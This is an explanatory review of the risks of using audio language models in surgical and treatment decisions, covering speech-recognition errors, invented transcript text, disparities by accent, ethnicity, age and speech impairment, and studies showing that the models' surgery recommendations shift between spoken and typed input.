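# Audio language models in surgical and treatment decisions: deployment risks and the validation they would need

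## Audio language models and their possible place in treatment decisions

An audio language model is a language model that takes sound, including speech, directly as input and answers in text or speech. Older voice assistants had to transcribe speech before language software could process it. Examples of audio language models include Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime and Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni. They are general-purpose products, so the same model that summarises a meeting will also answer questions about a painful knee, including whether it needs an operation.

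Clinics are an obvious place to try audio language models because much of medicine starts with a patient talking, and doctors have taken up AI quickly. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a survey by the physicians' network Doximity in which more than half of the doctors said they use AI daily, increasingly for clinical questions as well as paperwork. Speech systems in hospitals still deal mostly with records and phone calls, so letting one influence which treatment a patient gets, or whether a surgeon operates, would be a much larger step.

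A patient who has had low back pain for eight months, long enough for doctors to call it chronic, might tell a system at a clinic where it hurts, what makes it worse, that the pain sometimes runs down the left leg, and that the foot is not numb. From this spoken description, the system would suggest either conservative care (exercise, physiotherapy, pain relief) or referral to a spine surgeon.

### From sound to an answer

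A microphone produces a long list of numbers that track air pressure. A language model works on vectors, which are lists of numbers standing for words or pieces of words. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (NAVER Cloud HyperCLOVA X Team, 2026) describes step by step how the team's Korean-English model converts the microphone's numbers into vectors.

The software first resamples the recording to 16,000 values per second. It then measures the energy in each of 128 frequency bands over overlapping 25-millisecond windows, which start every 10 milliseconds. The result is a log-mel spectrogram, which shows how the energy in each band changes over time. An encoder, a neural network trained on large amounts of speech, converts the spectrogram into vectors. HyperCLOVA's encoder derives from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, and produces 25 vectors per second, so each covers about 40 milliseconds. A small network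 then converts each vector to 4,096 numbers, the length the language model uses for words.

The model then processes the vectors from the patient's account and the typed instruction (for example, "Should this patient see a spine surgeon?") as one sequence, and predicts its answer one piece of text at a time. A minute of speech, about 150 words, becomes 1,500 vectors, which leaves room for a good deal of information besides the words.

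How much of the sound survives depends on how a developer compresses it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes an encoder that produces only 6.25 vectors per second, each covering 160 milliseconds. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), on an open Swiss model, describes software that replaces each stretch of 600 sound samples with one entry from a fixed list of 4,096, which yields 40 tokens (the units a language model reads) per second. The Apertus developers also scale every recording to the same peak loudness, so a patient who can hardly raise their voice comes in as loud as one who shouts. According to Google's developer guide *Audio understanding*, Gemini uses 32 tokens per second and merges all the channels of a recording into one, so even if a clinic records doctor and patient on separate microphones, the model doesn't receive their voices separately.

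HyperCLOVA represents audio with both continuous vectors and tokens from a fixed list. Its developers reason that the vectors preserve fine acoustic detail, while the tokens are compact and easier to generate when the model has to speak.

### The transcript as a bottleneck

The alternative is a transcribe-then-reason system, which engineers usually call a cascade. A speech recogniser transcribes the words, and a text model works only from that transcript. *AuRA* (2026), a paper on speech-model design, calls cascades practical because they reuse mature recognisers, but describes the transcript as a bottleneck between speech and language.

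Transcription mainly loses voice cues, meaning everything in speech except the words, such as pitch, pace, accent, breathlessness, emotion, and how old the speaker sounds. The back-pain patient's transcript might read "it's not too bad, I manage" and leave out the gasp as the patient shifted in the chair. Transcription can also introduce errors that the text model can't check against the recording, such as dropping the "not" from "the foot is not numb".

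A cascade has an advantage in a clinic, though, because a doctor can read the transcript, which is everything the text model received about the consultation. An audio language model need not produce a transcript. If asked, it can generate one, but that is another output of the model and is not guaranteed to match what the model relied on for its advice.

Direct access to the sound ought to make audio language models better listeners, and Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, set out to check whether it does. The paper starts from a definition. Let A be the audio, T the transcript and Y the right answer to some task. The acoustic surplus is

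I(A; Y) − I(T; Y),

where I, the mutual information, measures how far knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the surplus is close to zero, the transcript already contains all that the task needs, and an audio model should give the same answers as a cascade, including the same wrong ones. To make the comparison fair, Billa paired the Whisper recogniser with the very language model that sits inside each open audio model, so that any difference had to come from the handling of sound.

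The audio model Ultravox was nearly indistinguishable from its cascade. When the two sorted news stories by topic, their agreement score was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and when both were wrong they chose the same wrong label 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio differed more from its cascade but did no better. Billa found that two of the models formed something close to a literal transcript in their intermediate layers and needed it to do the tasks. Even on recognising emotion in dialogue, where the voice should help, the three open audio models scored between 30% and 44%, against 52% for the strongest cascade. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the only closed model tested, matched the cascade on emotion and beat it on some tasks in clean audio, but fell behind when background babble was as loud as the speaker.

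None of this was medical, most of the speech was synthetic, and the models are now some generations old, so the numbers should not be applied to a consulting room in late 2026. The method does transfer well, and others have taken up the basic comparison. *ESCUCHA* (2026), a Spanish speech benchmark, includes a cascade among its baselines to test whether transcription would have been enough. In the case of the back-pain patient, a clinic that buys an audio model hoping it will detect pain in the voice may be paying extra for a model that only transcribes.

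### Five roles, and which of them speech systems fill

Clinical decision support is software that gives information or recommendations to help decide on a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Only some uses of a speech system meet this definition. In rough order of increasing risk, a speech system could write the visit note, take a history, sort patients by urgency, list treatment options, or recommend one treatment. The law treats these uses differently, and hospitals have adopted them at very different rates.

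Nearly all clinical use of these models is for writing notes. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account of the Cleveland Clinic's rollout, describes how the tools, known as ambient scribes, work. With consent, the software records the conversation, a language model turns the recording into a formatted draft, and the clinician reviews, edits and signs it. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that 1,744 (62.6%) of the 2,784 US hospitals using records software from Epic, the largest vendor, had adopted a scribe as of June 2025. That figure somewhat overstates use, since it includes hospitals whose parent health system had installed a scribe or was still doing so. Figures for individual doctors are a better guide to actual use. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026),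 28% of respondents used AI for visit notes, charts or billing codes. *Ambient AI adoption isn't going as planned* (Bruce, 2026) reports that adoption at Stanford Health Care had reached 48%, when executives had expected 30%. Use was lower in Britain, where 14% of the 1,003 general practitioners in *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey from August 2025, were using a scribe.

When an AI scribe drafts a note, the doctor still makes the decision and, having been in the room, can correct the draft. But drafts do contain errors, and those the doctor misses can still affect treatment. If the scribe omits a patient's leg pain and the doctor signs the note without noticing, the surgeon who later reads the referral starts with an incomplete account of the patient's symptoms.

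Taking the history is riskier, because the system chooses the questions and a symptom it never asks about may never come up. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2026), AMIE, a conversational system from Google, took histories from real patients before urgent care appointments. Human supervisors watched every conversation live and never had to stop one. The study had no comparison group, so it shows little beyond feasibility. Published tests of systems that use live voice and video have involved only simulated patients. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) introduced a system built on Gemini in which a "Talker" holds the conversation and responds to cues such as laboured breathing, while a "Clinical Planner" tracks the symptoms gathered so far and redirects the Talker when it misses something.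 *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) tested a video version of AMIE with 15 professional patient actors and compared it with ten US primary care physicians. An actor can portray back pain convincingly, but examining the actor would not reveal an injured disc, as it might in a real patient.

AI is already being used to sort real patients by urgency. Hughes (2026) reported on December 3, in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, that the North Carolina institute is putting an AI voice agent on its nurse triage line at all eight locations. In the pilot, the share of calls going straight to triage nurses fell by nearly two-thirds. That figure measures workload, not whether the agent handled the diverted calls correctly. A mistake could be serious for someone with back pain, because new trouble controlling the bladder can mean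 that something is pressing on the nerves at the base of the spine, and that patient needs to go to a hospital the same day.

Triage also shows that the order of risk is only rough. Giving an experienced surgeon a wrong list of options may do less harm than wrongly telling a caller "this can wait" when no nurse is on the line.

Doctors already routinely use AI to list options, but through a text platform. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (October 2026) describes how 950,000 US clinicians used OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinical information. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Just over half of the queries (51.9%) concerned clinical decisions, mainly treatment and management, and clinicians often asked about fields outside their own specialty. This closely matches the back-pain case, where the person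 deciding whether to refer is usually not a spine specialist. But a clinician who writes the question has already decided which parts of the patient's story matter, whereas an audio language model would take the story directly from the patient.

The last role is recommending one treatment. There is no public sign that any hospital routinely uses an audio language model to recommend surgery or choose a treatment, or that any regulator has authorised one to do so.

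The technical barrier to trying it is still low. Google gives developers a few lines of code for sending a recording and a question to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Mistral's Voxtral, Google's Gemma 4 and NVIDIA's Audio Flamingo 3 also accept speech. NAVER publishes HyperCLOVA's weights under a licence that allows commercial use on certain conditions, so another company could build the model into a product for clinics. The makers offer such a company little guidance. Google's audio guide lists uses such as transcription, translation, summaries and emotion detection, but gives no medical examples. Its only caution, which applies to any use, is that outputs can be inaccurate or biased and that human evaluation is essential to limit harm.

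### Why surgery is a hard test

*MedVoiceBias* (Tam and Chen, 2025), the first systematic study of how a patient's voice affects medical advice from audio language models, uses yes-or-no surgery decisions as its test because the stakes are high and the answers are easy to count. Clinical guidelines should apply regardless of who the patient is, but unequal access to major surgery is documented, and the decisions involve enough uncertainty for bias to show. For example, doctors may use a patient's age as a proxy for frailty, when it is frailty that affects the risk of an operation. Some differences between groups reflect need rather than bias. Women have more operations for some conditions, such as an inflamed gallbladder, because they need them more often.

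Even with typed case descriptions instead of a voice, the six models in the study, which included GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave the right answer about surgery only 55.5% to 76.2% of the time. Current models may well do better.

Tam and Chen let the models answer "maybe" but counted it together with "no". This hides a distinction that matters for back pain, because "maybe" is the right answer for many people with chronic pain, who could try a course of physiotherapy and be reassessed in three months. A surgeon cannot undo a spinal fusion, whereas a patient who starts with exercise can usually still have the operation later. Waiting also has risks, since a compressed nerve may not recover fully if the surgeon gets to it late. A referral does not commit the patient to surgery, because the surgeon will still examine them and look at scans, but a patient who is never referred does not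 get that check.

Testing the system also requires an intended use and a reference standard. The intended use states who will use the system, for which patients and for which decision, and developers test the system against it. "Helps general practitioners decide whether to refer adults with chronic low back pain to a spine surgeon" is specific enough to test, but "answers questions about back pain" is not. The reference standard is the judgement or outcome that counts as correct. Competent surgeons can disagree about the same patient, so a panel's majority vote may reflect only one school of opinion. Following patients to see how they fare avoids the vote, but someone who improves after an operation might have improved without it, and nobody can observe both outcomes in the same patient.

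## Errors in recognising what patients say

A system that advises on back pain must first recognise the patient's words correctly. Researchers have measured this step closely, mostly in speech recognisers that produce a transcript. Their results apply directly to ambient scribes and to systems that transcribe speech before reasoning about it, and partly to audio language models.

### Word error rate

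The usual measure is the word error rate. A researcher aligns the recogniser's transcript with a reference transcript that a person has checked, then counts the words that the recogniser substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I). With N words in the reference, Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, give the formula as

WER = (S + D + I) / N.

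Suppose the back-pain patient says, "It runs down my left leg when I sit for long, but I have no numbness in the foot itself." That is 20 words. If the recogniser drops "no" and gets everything else right, the word error rate is 1/20, or 5%. But the transcript describes a numb foot, which can mean pressure on a nerve and would strengthen the case for seeing a surgeon. If another recogniser drops "it", "my", "for", "the" and "itself", its error rate is 5/20, or 25%, but the meaning stays the same. A wrong dose is just as easy to miss, because writing "fifty" when the patient takes fifteen milligrams of codeine also counts as one error.

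A word error rate averaged over a whole consultation does not show which words were misrecognised. Ten minutes of talk is about 1,500 words, so a rate of 5% means about 75 errors, which could fall on "um" or on "no".

In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) tested how well word error rate (WER) tracks clinical harm. They collected 298 patient utterances that a speech recogniser had got at least partly wrong, 123 from real calls after cataract surgery and 175 from mock general practice consultations. Two clinicians compared each transcript with the correct wording and judged whether someone with only the transcript would have misunderstood the patient's condition. Word error rate was poor at separating harmful errors from harmless ones. Scores that compare meaning did somewhat better, but not reliably.

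Judging harm is uncertain, since the two clinicians agreed on only 79% of the utterances before they settled their differences. Ellis and colleagues then tuned instructions for Gemini 2.5 Pro to make the same judgements. On 50 held-out utterances, it matched the labels the clinicians had settled on 90% of the time, compared with 94% and 80% for the clinicians' own initial labels. That could make it practical to screen transcripts in bulk, although the test was small and the settled labels came from the same two clinicians.

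### Counting the words that matter

One remedy is to score only the clinically important words. *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (2025), a survey, gives a medical-concept version of the formula:

MC-WER = (Sₘ + Dₘ + Iₘ) / M × 100,

where M is the number of medical concepts in the reference and the errors on top are errors in those concepts. A phrase such as "spinal stenosis" counts as one concept, so getting half of it right earns nothing.

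*MedWER* (Behling, 2026) also scores errors on medical terms separately, using a fixed list of 19,373 drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury so that two laboratories scoring the same transcripts get the same result. In a set of mock general practice consultations, the listed terms made up only 2.7% of the words. A recogniser could get all of them wrong and every other word right, and still have a word error rate below 3%.

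Behling's measurements show that the error rate on medical terms can differ widely from the rate on all words. On recordings of accented English full of drug names, a small version of Whisper got 23.0% of all words wrong but 30.8% of medical terms. On the mock consultations, MedASR, a recogniser trained on doctors' dictation, had an overall error rate of 42.8%, compared with Whisper's 19.1%, but the two were about level on medical terms, at 24.5% and 23.4%.

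But Behling's measure would miss both back-pain errors. It covers drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury, but not negations or numbers on their own, so a transcript with "numbness" for "no numbness" and "fifty" for "fifteen" could score zero errors. Tests of the back-pain system would need separate error counts for negations, numbers, units of time, and left and right.

### Error rates in medical conversations

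Published word error rates for medical speech range from under 3% to about 50%, largely because the recordings differ. Schuster, Trögele and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking von ASR-Modellen im deutschen medizinischen Kontext*, tested 29 recognisers on simulated German consultations. The best made errors in fewer than 3% of words, but others did much worse, particularly on medical terms and dialect. Tran, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Recording Hardware Matter for Clinical Speech Recognition?*, had people re-enact 35 real primary care visits and recorded them on five devices at once, including a smartphone and a clip-on microphone. The median error rates of six recognisers ranged from 16.7% to 20.7%, and the choice of recogniser mattered more than the device.

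Dictation is easier to transcribe because one person reads prepared text, but systems still have trouble with specialist words. *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* (O’Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2025) tested ten systems on 200 dictated summaries. The best one paired OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe with a language model that corrected its text, which cut the error rate on clinical terms from 7.7% to 3.5%. The correction worked where only one word made sense, such as when the recogniser had described an "unerupted" tooth as "uninterrupted". It is much less likely to restore a missing "no", because a patient with numbness is as plausible as one without. Errors that changed the clinical meaning appeared in 2% of the best system's transcripts and, with background noise, in 66% of those from Dragon Medical One, a product made for healthcare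 dictation.

Patients also give many important answers in very few words. Yu, Vergez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems in Home Healthcare Settings*, ran Amazon's recogniser on 4,002 utterances from home-care patients. The error rate was 39% for utterances of four to eight words and fell as they grew longer. They left out utterances shorter than four words, which would exclude most answers to "Any numbness?". The review *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* describes tests in which Google's and Amazon's systems got "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" wrong more than 90% of the time, usually by dropping or distorting them.

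**Noise and other voices.** Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, tested how noise affects clinical meaning. They transcribed 272 simulated consultations with Whisper and had a language model turn each transcript into a structured note, then repeated the process with noise added to the same recordings and nothing else changed. Steady office, cafeteria or traffic noise, with the speech about 30 times as strong as the noise, raised the word error rate only from 16.5% to 17.3%. But the share of unsafe notes, those with at least one error that could plausibly put the patient at risk, doubled from 13.6% to 27.2%.

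Lost words may not explain all of that rise. At this noise level, Jiang and colleagues counted about 273 new errors of clinical fact for every 100 extra word errors, which suggests that the language model also reacted to trivial changes in wording. Even without added noise, the transcripts of 19.1% of the consultations contained at least one negation error, recording a finding as present when it was absent or the reverse.

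Background speech did far more damage. At the same relative loudness, it raised the share of unsafe notes to 66.9% because other people's words were mixed into the patient's account. In one transcript, a patient with an aching ankle also seemed to be taking metformin, a diabetes drug. However, *Benchmarking speech-to-text robustness in noisy emergency medical dialogues* (Moser, Stanic and Sariyar, 2025) found that restaurant-style chatter barely affected six German speech recognisers. Its dialogues were synthetic, and such chatter may contain no single voice clear enough to transcribe.

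Jiang and colleagues also tried a safeguard in which a second pass of the language model removed any claim that it could not support with an exact quotation from the transcript. At the loudest noise level, this cut the share of unsafe notes from 40.4% to 33.5% with steady noise and from 91.5% to 71.0% with background speech. The check can catch claims the language model made up, but not the recogniser's errors, because a misheard "I have numbness" would still be an exact quotation from the transcript.

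Software can transcribe words correctly but attribute them to the wrong speaker. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of how ambient scribes work, describes how this error can turn a clinician's question into a patient's statement. For example, "Numbness in the foot?" could be recorded as a symptom the patient reported.

**Telephone calls.** A standard phone line carries 8,000 sound samples per second, half of what most recognisers expect, so it loses the high frequencies that help to tell "s" from "f". *The Voice on the Line* (2026), on non-medical voice agents, found that accuracy fell little on quiet phone calls and that the main losses were on noisy ones. Yu and colleagues measured fewer errors on calls with research assistants (19%) than in visits by clinicians (26%), probably in part because the visits contained more short utterances.

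### Invented text

Some speech recognisers write sentences that nobody spoke. Whisper, for example, generates a transcript word by word, like a language model, using both the audio and the words it has already written. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) explains that when the audio contains little or no speech, the model produces fluent text based only on which words usually follow one another.

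Zolkepli recounts an early measurement in people with a medical condition, in which Koenecke and colleagues (2024) ran more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank through Whisper. AphasiaBank is a collection of recordings for research on aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for instance because they described violence. Inventions were more common for speakers who paused for longer.

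Whisper's large-v3 version still invents text. When Zolkepli gave it 42 clips of room tone, the faint background sound of an empty room, it wrote words for 61.9% of them. It did the same for 97% of music clips. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier test by Barański and colleagues in which the same version produced text for 40.3% of clips without speech. These rates depend on the sounds chosen and on whether a stray full stop counts as text. They are not directly comparable with Koenecke's 1%, which is for clips that mostly contain speech. A consultation is closer to Koenecke's clips, but it has many pauses. If a doctor asks the back-pain patient about bladder control and the patient stops to think, a sentence invented during the pause would look like the patient's answer.

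A clinic can avoid much of this invented text by choosing a different recogniser. In O'Kane and colleagues' test of dictated records, an older version of Whisper invented text in 57 of 200 transcripts, one other system did so once, and the remaining eight never did. Training a recogniser to output nothing when no one is speaking is riskier, because it may also miss real speech. Zolkepli tested a version of Whisper whose developers had added recordings without speech to its training data. It wrote words for only 16.7% of the room-tone clips, but it recovered 41.1% of spoken phrases, against 69.8% for the original. In a clinic, a model like that might leave out a patient's quiet "no". Zolkepli got better results by also training on synthetic speech containing the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, which cut inventions on room tone to 2.4% and raised recovery of spoken phrases to 82.7%.

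### Errors in visit notes

Ambient scribes add a second source of error, because a language model rewrites the transcript as a note. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences from such notes across 18 experimental set-ups. They found invented content in 1.47% of sentences and omissions at a rate of 3.45%, and judged 44% of the inventions serious enough to affect diagnosis or management. If inventions occurred independently across sentences, about a quarter of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one, and about one in eight would contain a serious one.

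*Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six scribes for primary care and found that all of them left something out. Doctors may find omissions harder to catch than invented details, because nothing on the page looks wrong. Scribes also get drug details wrong. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe that also received video of simulated medication histories got 46 of 2,160 details (2%) wrong. It recorded a 145 mg tablet as 160 mg, and noted no known allergies for a patient who was allergic to prawns.

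An AI scribe can also repeat an interpreter's mistakes. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* planted 20 interpreter errors in simulated visits, and two commercial scribes carried 11 and 12 of them into their notes. Of the ten errors in interpreting the patient's words, one scribe copied eight and the other copied all ten. If the interpreter leaves out the patient's leg pain, the scribe cannot recover it from the interpreter's English.

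### Speakers whom recognisers serve less well

In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial speech recognisers and found an average word error rate of 35% for Black American speakers and 19% for white ones. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) reports that the gap remained when Koenecke's team compared identical phrases, so it came from how the systems processed the sound, not from differences in wording. Scott and colleagues tested four commercial systems as they stood in 2022, using word lists read by 16 people, and found smaller gaps, with error rates of 15% for white speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for speakers from the Yakama nation and 23% for Chicano speakers.

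Healthcare recordings show the same pattern. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*, a review, cites Zolnoori and colleagues' study of home-care visits, in which Amazon's general recogniser had a median error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients. All four systems tested did worse for Black patients. *Beyond Time Saved* adds that the largest differences were in emotional and social language, which nurses use to judge how a patient is coping.

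The newest recognisers make far fewer errors, but the gap between ethnic groups has not narrowed at the same rate. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) measured word error rates by ethnicity for several generations of open models. The last two columns below are ratios and differences calculated from its figures.

| Recogniser | White speakers | Black speakers | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
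| wav2vec2-large | 26.3% | 41.6% | 15.3 | 1.6 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 9.4% | 10.2% | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 2.8% | 8.5% | 5.7 | 3.0 |

The newest model in the table makes fewer errors with Black speakers than either of the others, but still three times as many as it makes with white speakers. This gap is nearly gone with Whisper large-v3, though the same paper reports a wide gap by accent for that model, with error rates of 19.0% for Indian English and 3.6% for Canadian English. For Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, the rates are 7.8% and 4.6%. A clinic therefore can't assume that a more accurate model is fairer, or that a model that is fair across one set of groups, such as race, is also fair across another, such as accent.

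Dialect and mixed speech cause similar problems outside English. *The MediVoice implementation journey* describes a scribe pilot in which transcription worked well in English, Mandarin and Malay but less well in Hokkien and Cantonese, in consultations that mixed languages, and when people wore masks.

Age matters because many back-pain patients are older. *Back to Basics* (2026) attributes recognisers' trouble with older voices to quieter, breathier, hoarser speech and slower articulation. *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) summarises earlier work in which accuracy was highest for younger and middle-aged adults, lower for older adults and lowest for children, though one study found no age effect. The evidence on sex is mixed. Most studies in that summary found more errors for women, but *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African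 American English* (2026) found more for men in every system it tested.

The largest gaps in recognition accuracy involve speech impairments. Dysarthria is slurred or weak speech caused by a disorder of the nerves or muscles, such as Parkinson's disease. In *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026) tested 25 systems on 11,218 recorded utterances from 437 people with Parkinson's, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or ALS, a progressive nerve disease. Clinicians had rated how impaired each recording sounded. The best recogniser had an error rate of 4.4% on speech in the normal range, 11.3% at the next level of severity, 35.7% at the third and 47.7% at the fourth. Its overall rate of 13.4% understates the errors on severely impaired speech, because only about one utterance in seven was at the third level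 or worse.

*Task-Dependent Linguistic Measures in Aphasia Discourse* (2026) cites a comparison of four speech recognisers on aphasic speech. The best had a median error rate of about 21%, and all four under-represented verbs. *AphaVoice* (2026) cites earlier research with error rates from 20% to 60% and a mean of 38%. Patients with aphasia may also be less able to notice and correct a mistake when the system reads their account back to them.

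### What direct audio input changes

An audio language model can process speech without first reducing each word to a single written version, so in principle it can use the rest of the patient's account to interpret an unclear sound. Its input still includes the "uh-uh" that a recogniser deletes. There is some evidence that language models also help with difficult vocabulary. *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (2026) reports that recognisers built on them are noticeably better at names and key terms than traditional ones.

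Speech models still understand some speakers less accurately than others. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) tested two closed speech-to-speech models on spoken comprehension questions. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 answered 93.8% correctly for General American voices and 88.1% for Mandarin-accented ones. The second model's figures were 94.6% and 89.8%. Both models' error rates were about 1.9 times as high for the accent with the lowest accuracy as for General American, close to the ratio Koenecke and colleagues found for transcription in 2020.

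Direct audio input also did not help with impaired speech. In Moure and colleagues' test, the best audio language model, Qwen3-Omni, had an error rate of 13.8%, against 13.4% for the best speech recogniser, and several other audio language models did far worse. Telling the models the speaker's diagnosis made little difference or increased errors, and unrelated text in the prompt increased them nearly as much. Additional training on impaired speech cut the error rate of Mistral's Voxtral from 13.9% to 6.7%.

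Audio language models can also invent text, since they too generate words one after another. Moure and colleagues counted a transcript as hallucinated when its errors outnumbered the words spoken. Under the basic test conditions, 2.6% of Voxtral's transcripts met this definition. On badly distorted speech, models sometimes paraphrased, switched to German or Chinese, or refused to answer. Background voices also remain a risk, especially where the software merges all the microphones into one channel, as Gemini's does.

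A clinic that uses an audio model loses the transcript, which a doctor could have checked and which Ellis and colleagues' automated judge and Jiang and colleagues' quotation check both need. The clinic could run a separate recogniser on the same recording, but the audio model might have interpreted the speech differently. The transcript might correctly contain "no numbness" while the audio model had based its referral on a numb foot. A more direct check is to make the model list the findings it relied on, such as "numbness in the left foot: yes", before it gives its advice, so that the doctor can ask the patient about them. Developers would still have to test whether changing a finding on the list also changes the recommendation.

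## Different advice when the same case is spoken

A system can recognise every word a patient with back pain says and still give different advice than it would if it read the same words. If a model refers patients to a surgeon when a doctor types their history, but suggests exercise when patients say the same things aloud, then who sees a surgeon depends on the input method. Tam and Chen's MedVoiceBias, from November 2025, is still the main experiment on this problem.

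### How the experiment worked

Tam and Chen took 170 cases from DDXPlus, a public dataset of patient descriptions covering 49 conditions, and had a speech synthesiser read them aloud in 36 cloned voices. Twelve of the voices came from Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers' recordings. Six of these speakers were in their twenties and six were 60 or older, with equal numbers of men and women. Three annotators had to agree on how old each speaker sounded and whether they sounded male or female. This check was sensible because the speaker's stated age or sex did not match the voice in 23% of a sample of 200 recordings. The other 24 voices came from four young speakers in a dataset of expressive speech, each recorded in six styles: happy, laughing, sad, confused, carefully enunciated and whispered.

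The synthesiser lost quality on long passages, so the researchers generated the audio one sentence at a time. They made three versions of each sentence and kept the one that Whisper transcribed most accurately. Whisper still got 6.4% of the words wrong on average.

The six models were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni (3 and 7 billion parameters) and DeSTA2.5-Audio, an open research model. They received the cases in four forms: the original text, the text with a speaker profile added, a speech recogniser's transcript of the recording, and the recording itself. For each form, the models had to decide whether the patient needed surgery, answering directly in one set of runs and naming the probable disease first in the other (chain-of-thought prompting).

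### How often the models recommended surgery

The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model recommended surgery, according to Tam and Chen.

| Model | Direct answer: text | Direct answer: transcript | Direct answer: audio | Reasoning first: text | Reasoning first: transcript | Reasoning first: audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.5 | 19.4 | 5.3 | 14.7 | 11.2 | 12.4 |
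| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 14.1 | 0.6 | 7.6 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6 | 21.2 | 31.8 | 6.7 | 23.5 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 97.6 | 14.8 | 75.3 | 31.8 | 15.4 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 11.2 | 5.3 | 20.6 | 22.7 | 26.5 | 27.6 |
| DeSTA2.5 | 53.9 | 26.5 | 88.8 | 26.8 | 28.3 | 28.5 |

When GPT-4o-mini answered directly, it recommended surgery for 45 of the 170 patients from text and for 9 from audio, a fall of 80%. DeSTA2.5's surgery rate rose from 53.9% with text to 88.8% with audio. The difference between text and audio was statistically significant in four of the six models, two of which recommended less surgery from audio and two more. A clinic would therefore need to measure the effect in the model it uses before it could correct for it.

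Having the six models reason before answering reduced the average difference between text and audio from 15.4 percentage points to 4.3. The difference narrowed in four models but grew in the other two, from about 4 points to 11.5 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.6 to 1.1 in Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The speaker's apparent age also affected the advice. When answering directly, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B recommended surgery in 85.3% of cases with young voices and 73.5% with old ones, the widest age gap in the study. Four of the six models had a significant gap. Tam and Chen had expected reasoning first to focus the models on the disease, but the number with a significant gap rose to five. With reasoning, five models recommended less surgery for older voices, by 1.7 to 7.6 points, while Qwen2.5-Omni-3B now recommended more. The paper's text describes a fall in the average gap from 4.9 points to 3.7, but the rates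 in its table give 4.0 for direct answers, so the average hardly changed.

Differences between men's and women's voices were mostly smaller. DeSTA2.5 had the largest, recommending surgery in 93.5% of cases with men's voices and 83.7% with women's. When the models reasoned before answering, none had a significant difference, and the largest was 2 percentage points.

Rates varied little across the six speaking styles, but this probably reflects poor emotion recognition more than fairness. Five of the six models recognised the emotion in a voice 17% of the time or less, about the rate expected from guessing among six styles.

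### Whether the voice caused the change

Tam and Chen attribute GPT-4o-mini's fall to its sensitivity to voice cues. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) similarly cites the whole study as evidence that traits inferred from the voice, such as age, partly drive clinical decisions. GPT-4o-mini's results do not fit that interpretation well.

Before the main test, the researchers checked whether each model could identify a speaker's age and sex. GPT-4o-mini scored 0% on both. Guessing between "man" and "woman" would be right about half the time, so a zero probably means the model declined to answer. OpenAI trained the larger GPT-4o to be guarded about such questions, according to its documentation, quoted in Willison (2024). Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, had to exclude GPT-4o Audio from their gender recognition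 test because it consistently refused to guess.

GPT-4o-mini recommended surgery in 3.6% of cases with either young or old voices, and in 3.6% to 4.8% across the six speaking styles. A model might react to a trait it declines to name, but the fall in recommendations was about equally steep for every kind of voice, so the cause is more likely something that all the recordings shared. The model may have missed some of the words, or reasoned less well from sound than from text. It may also have moved from "yes" to "maybe", which the study counted as "no".

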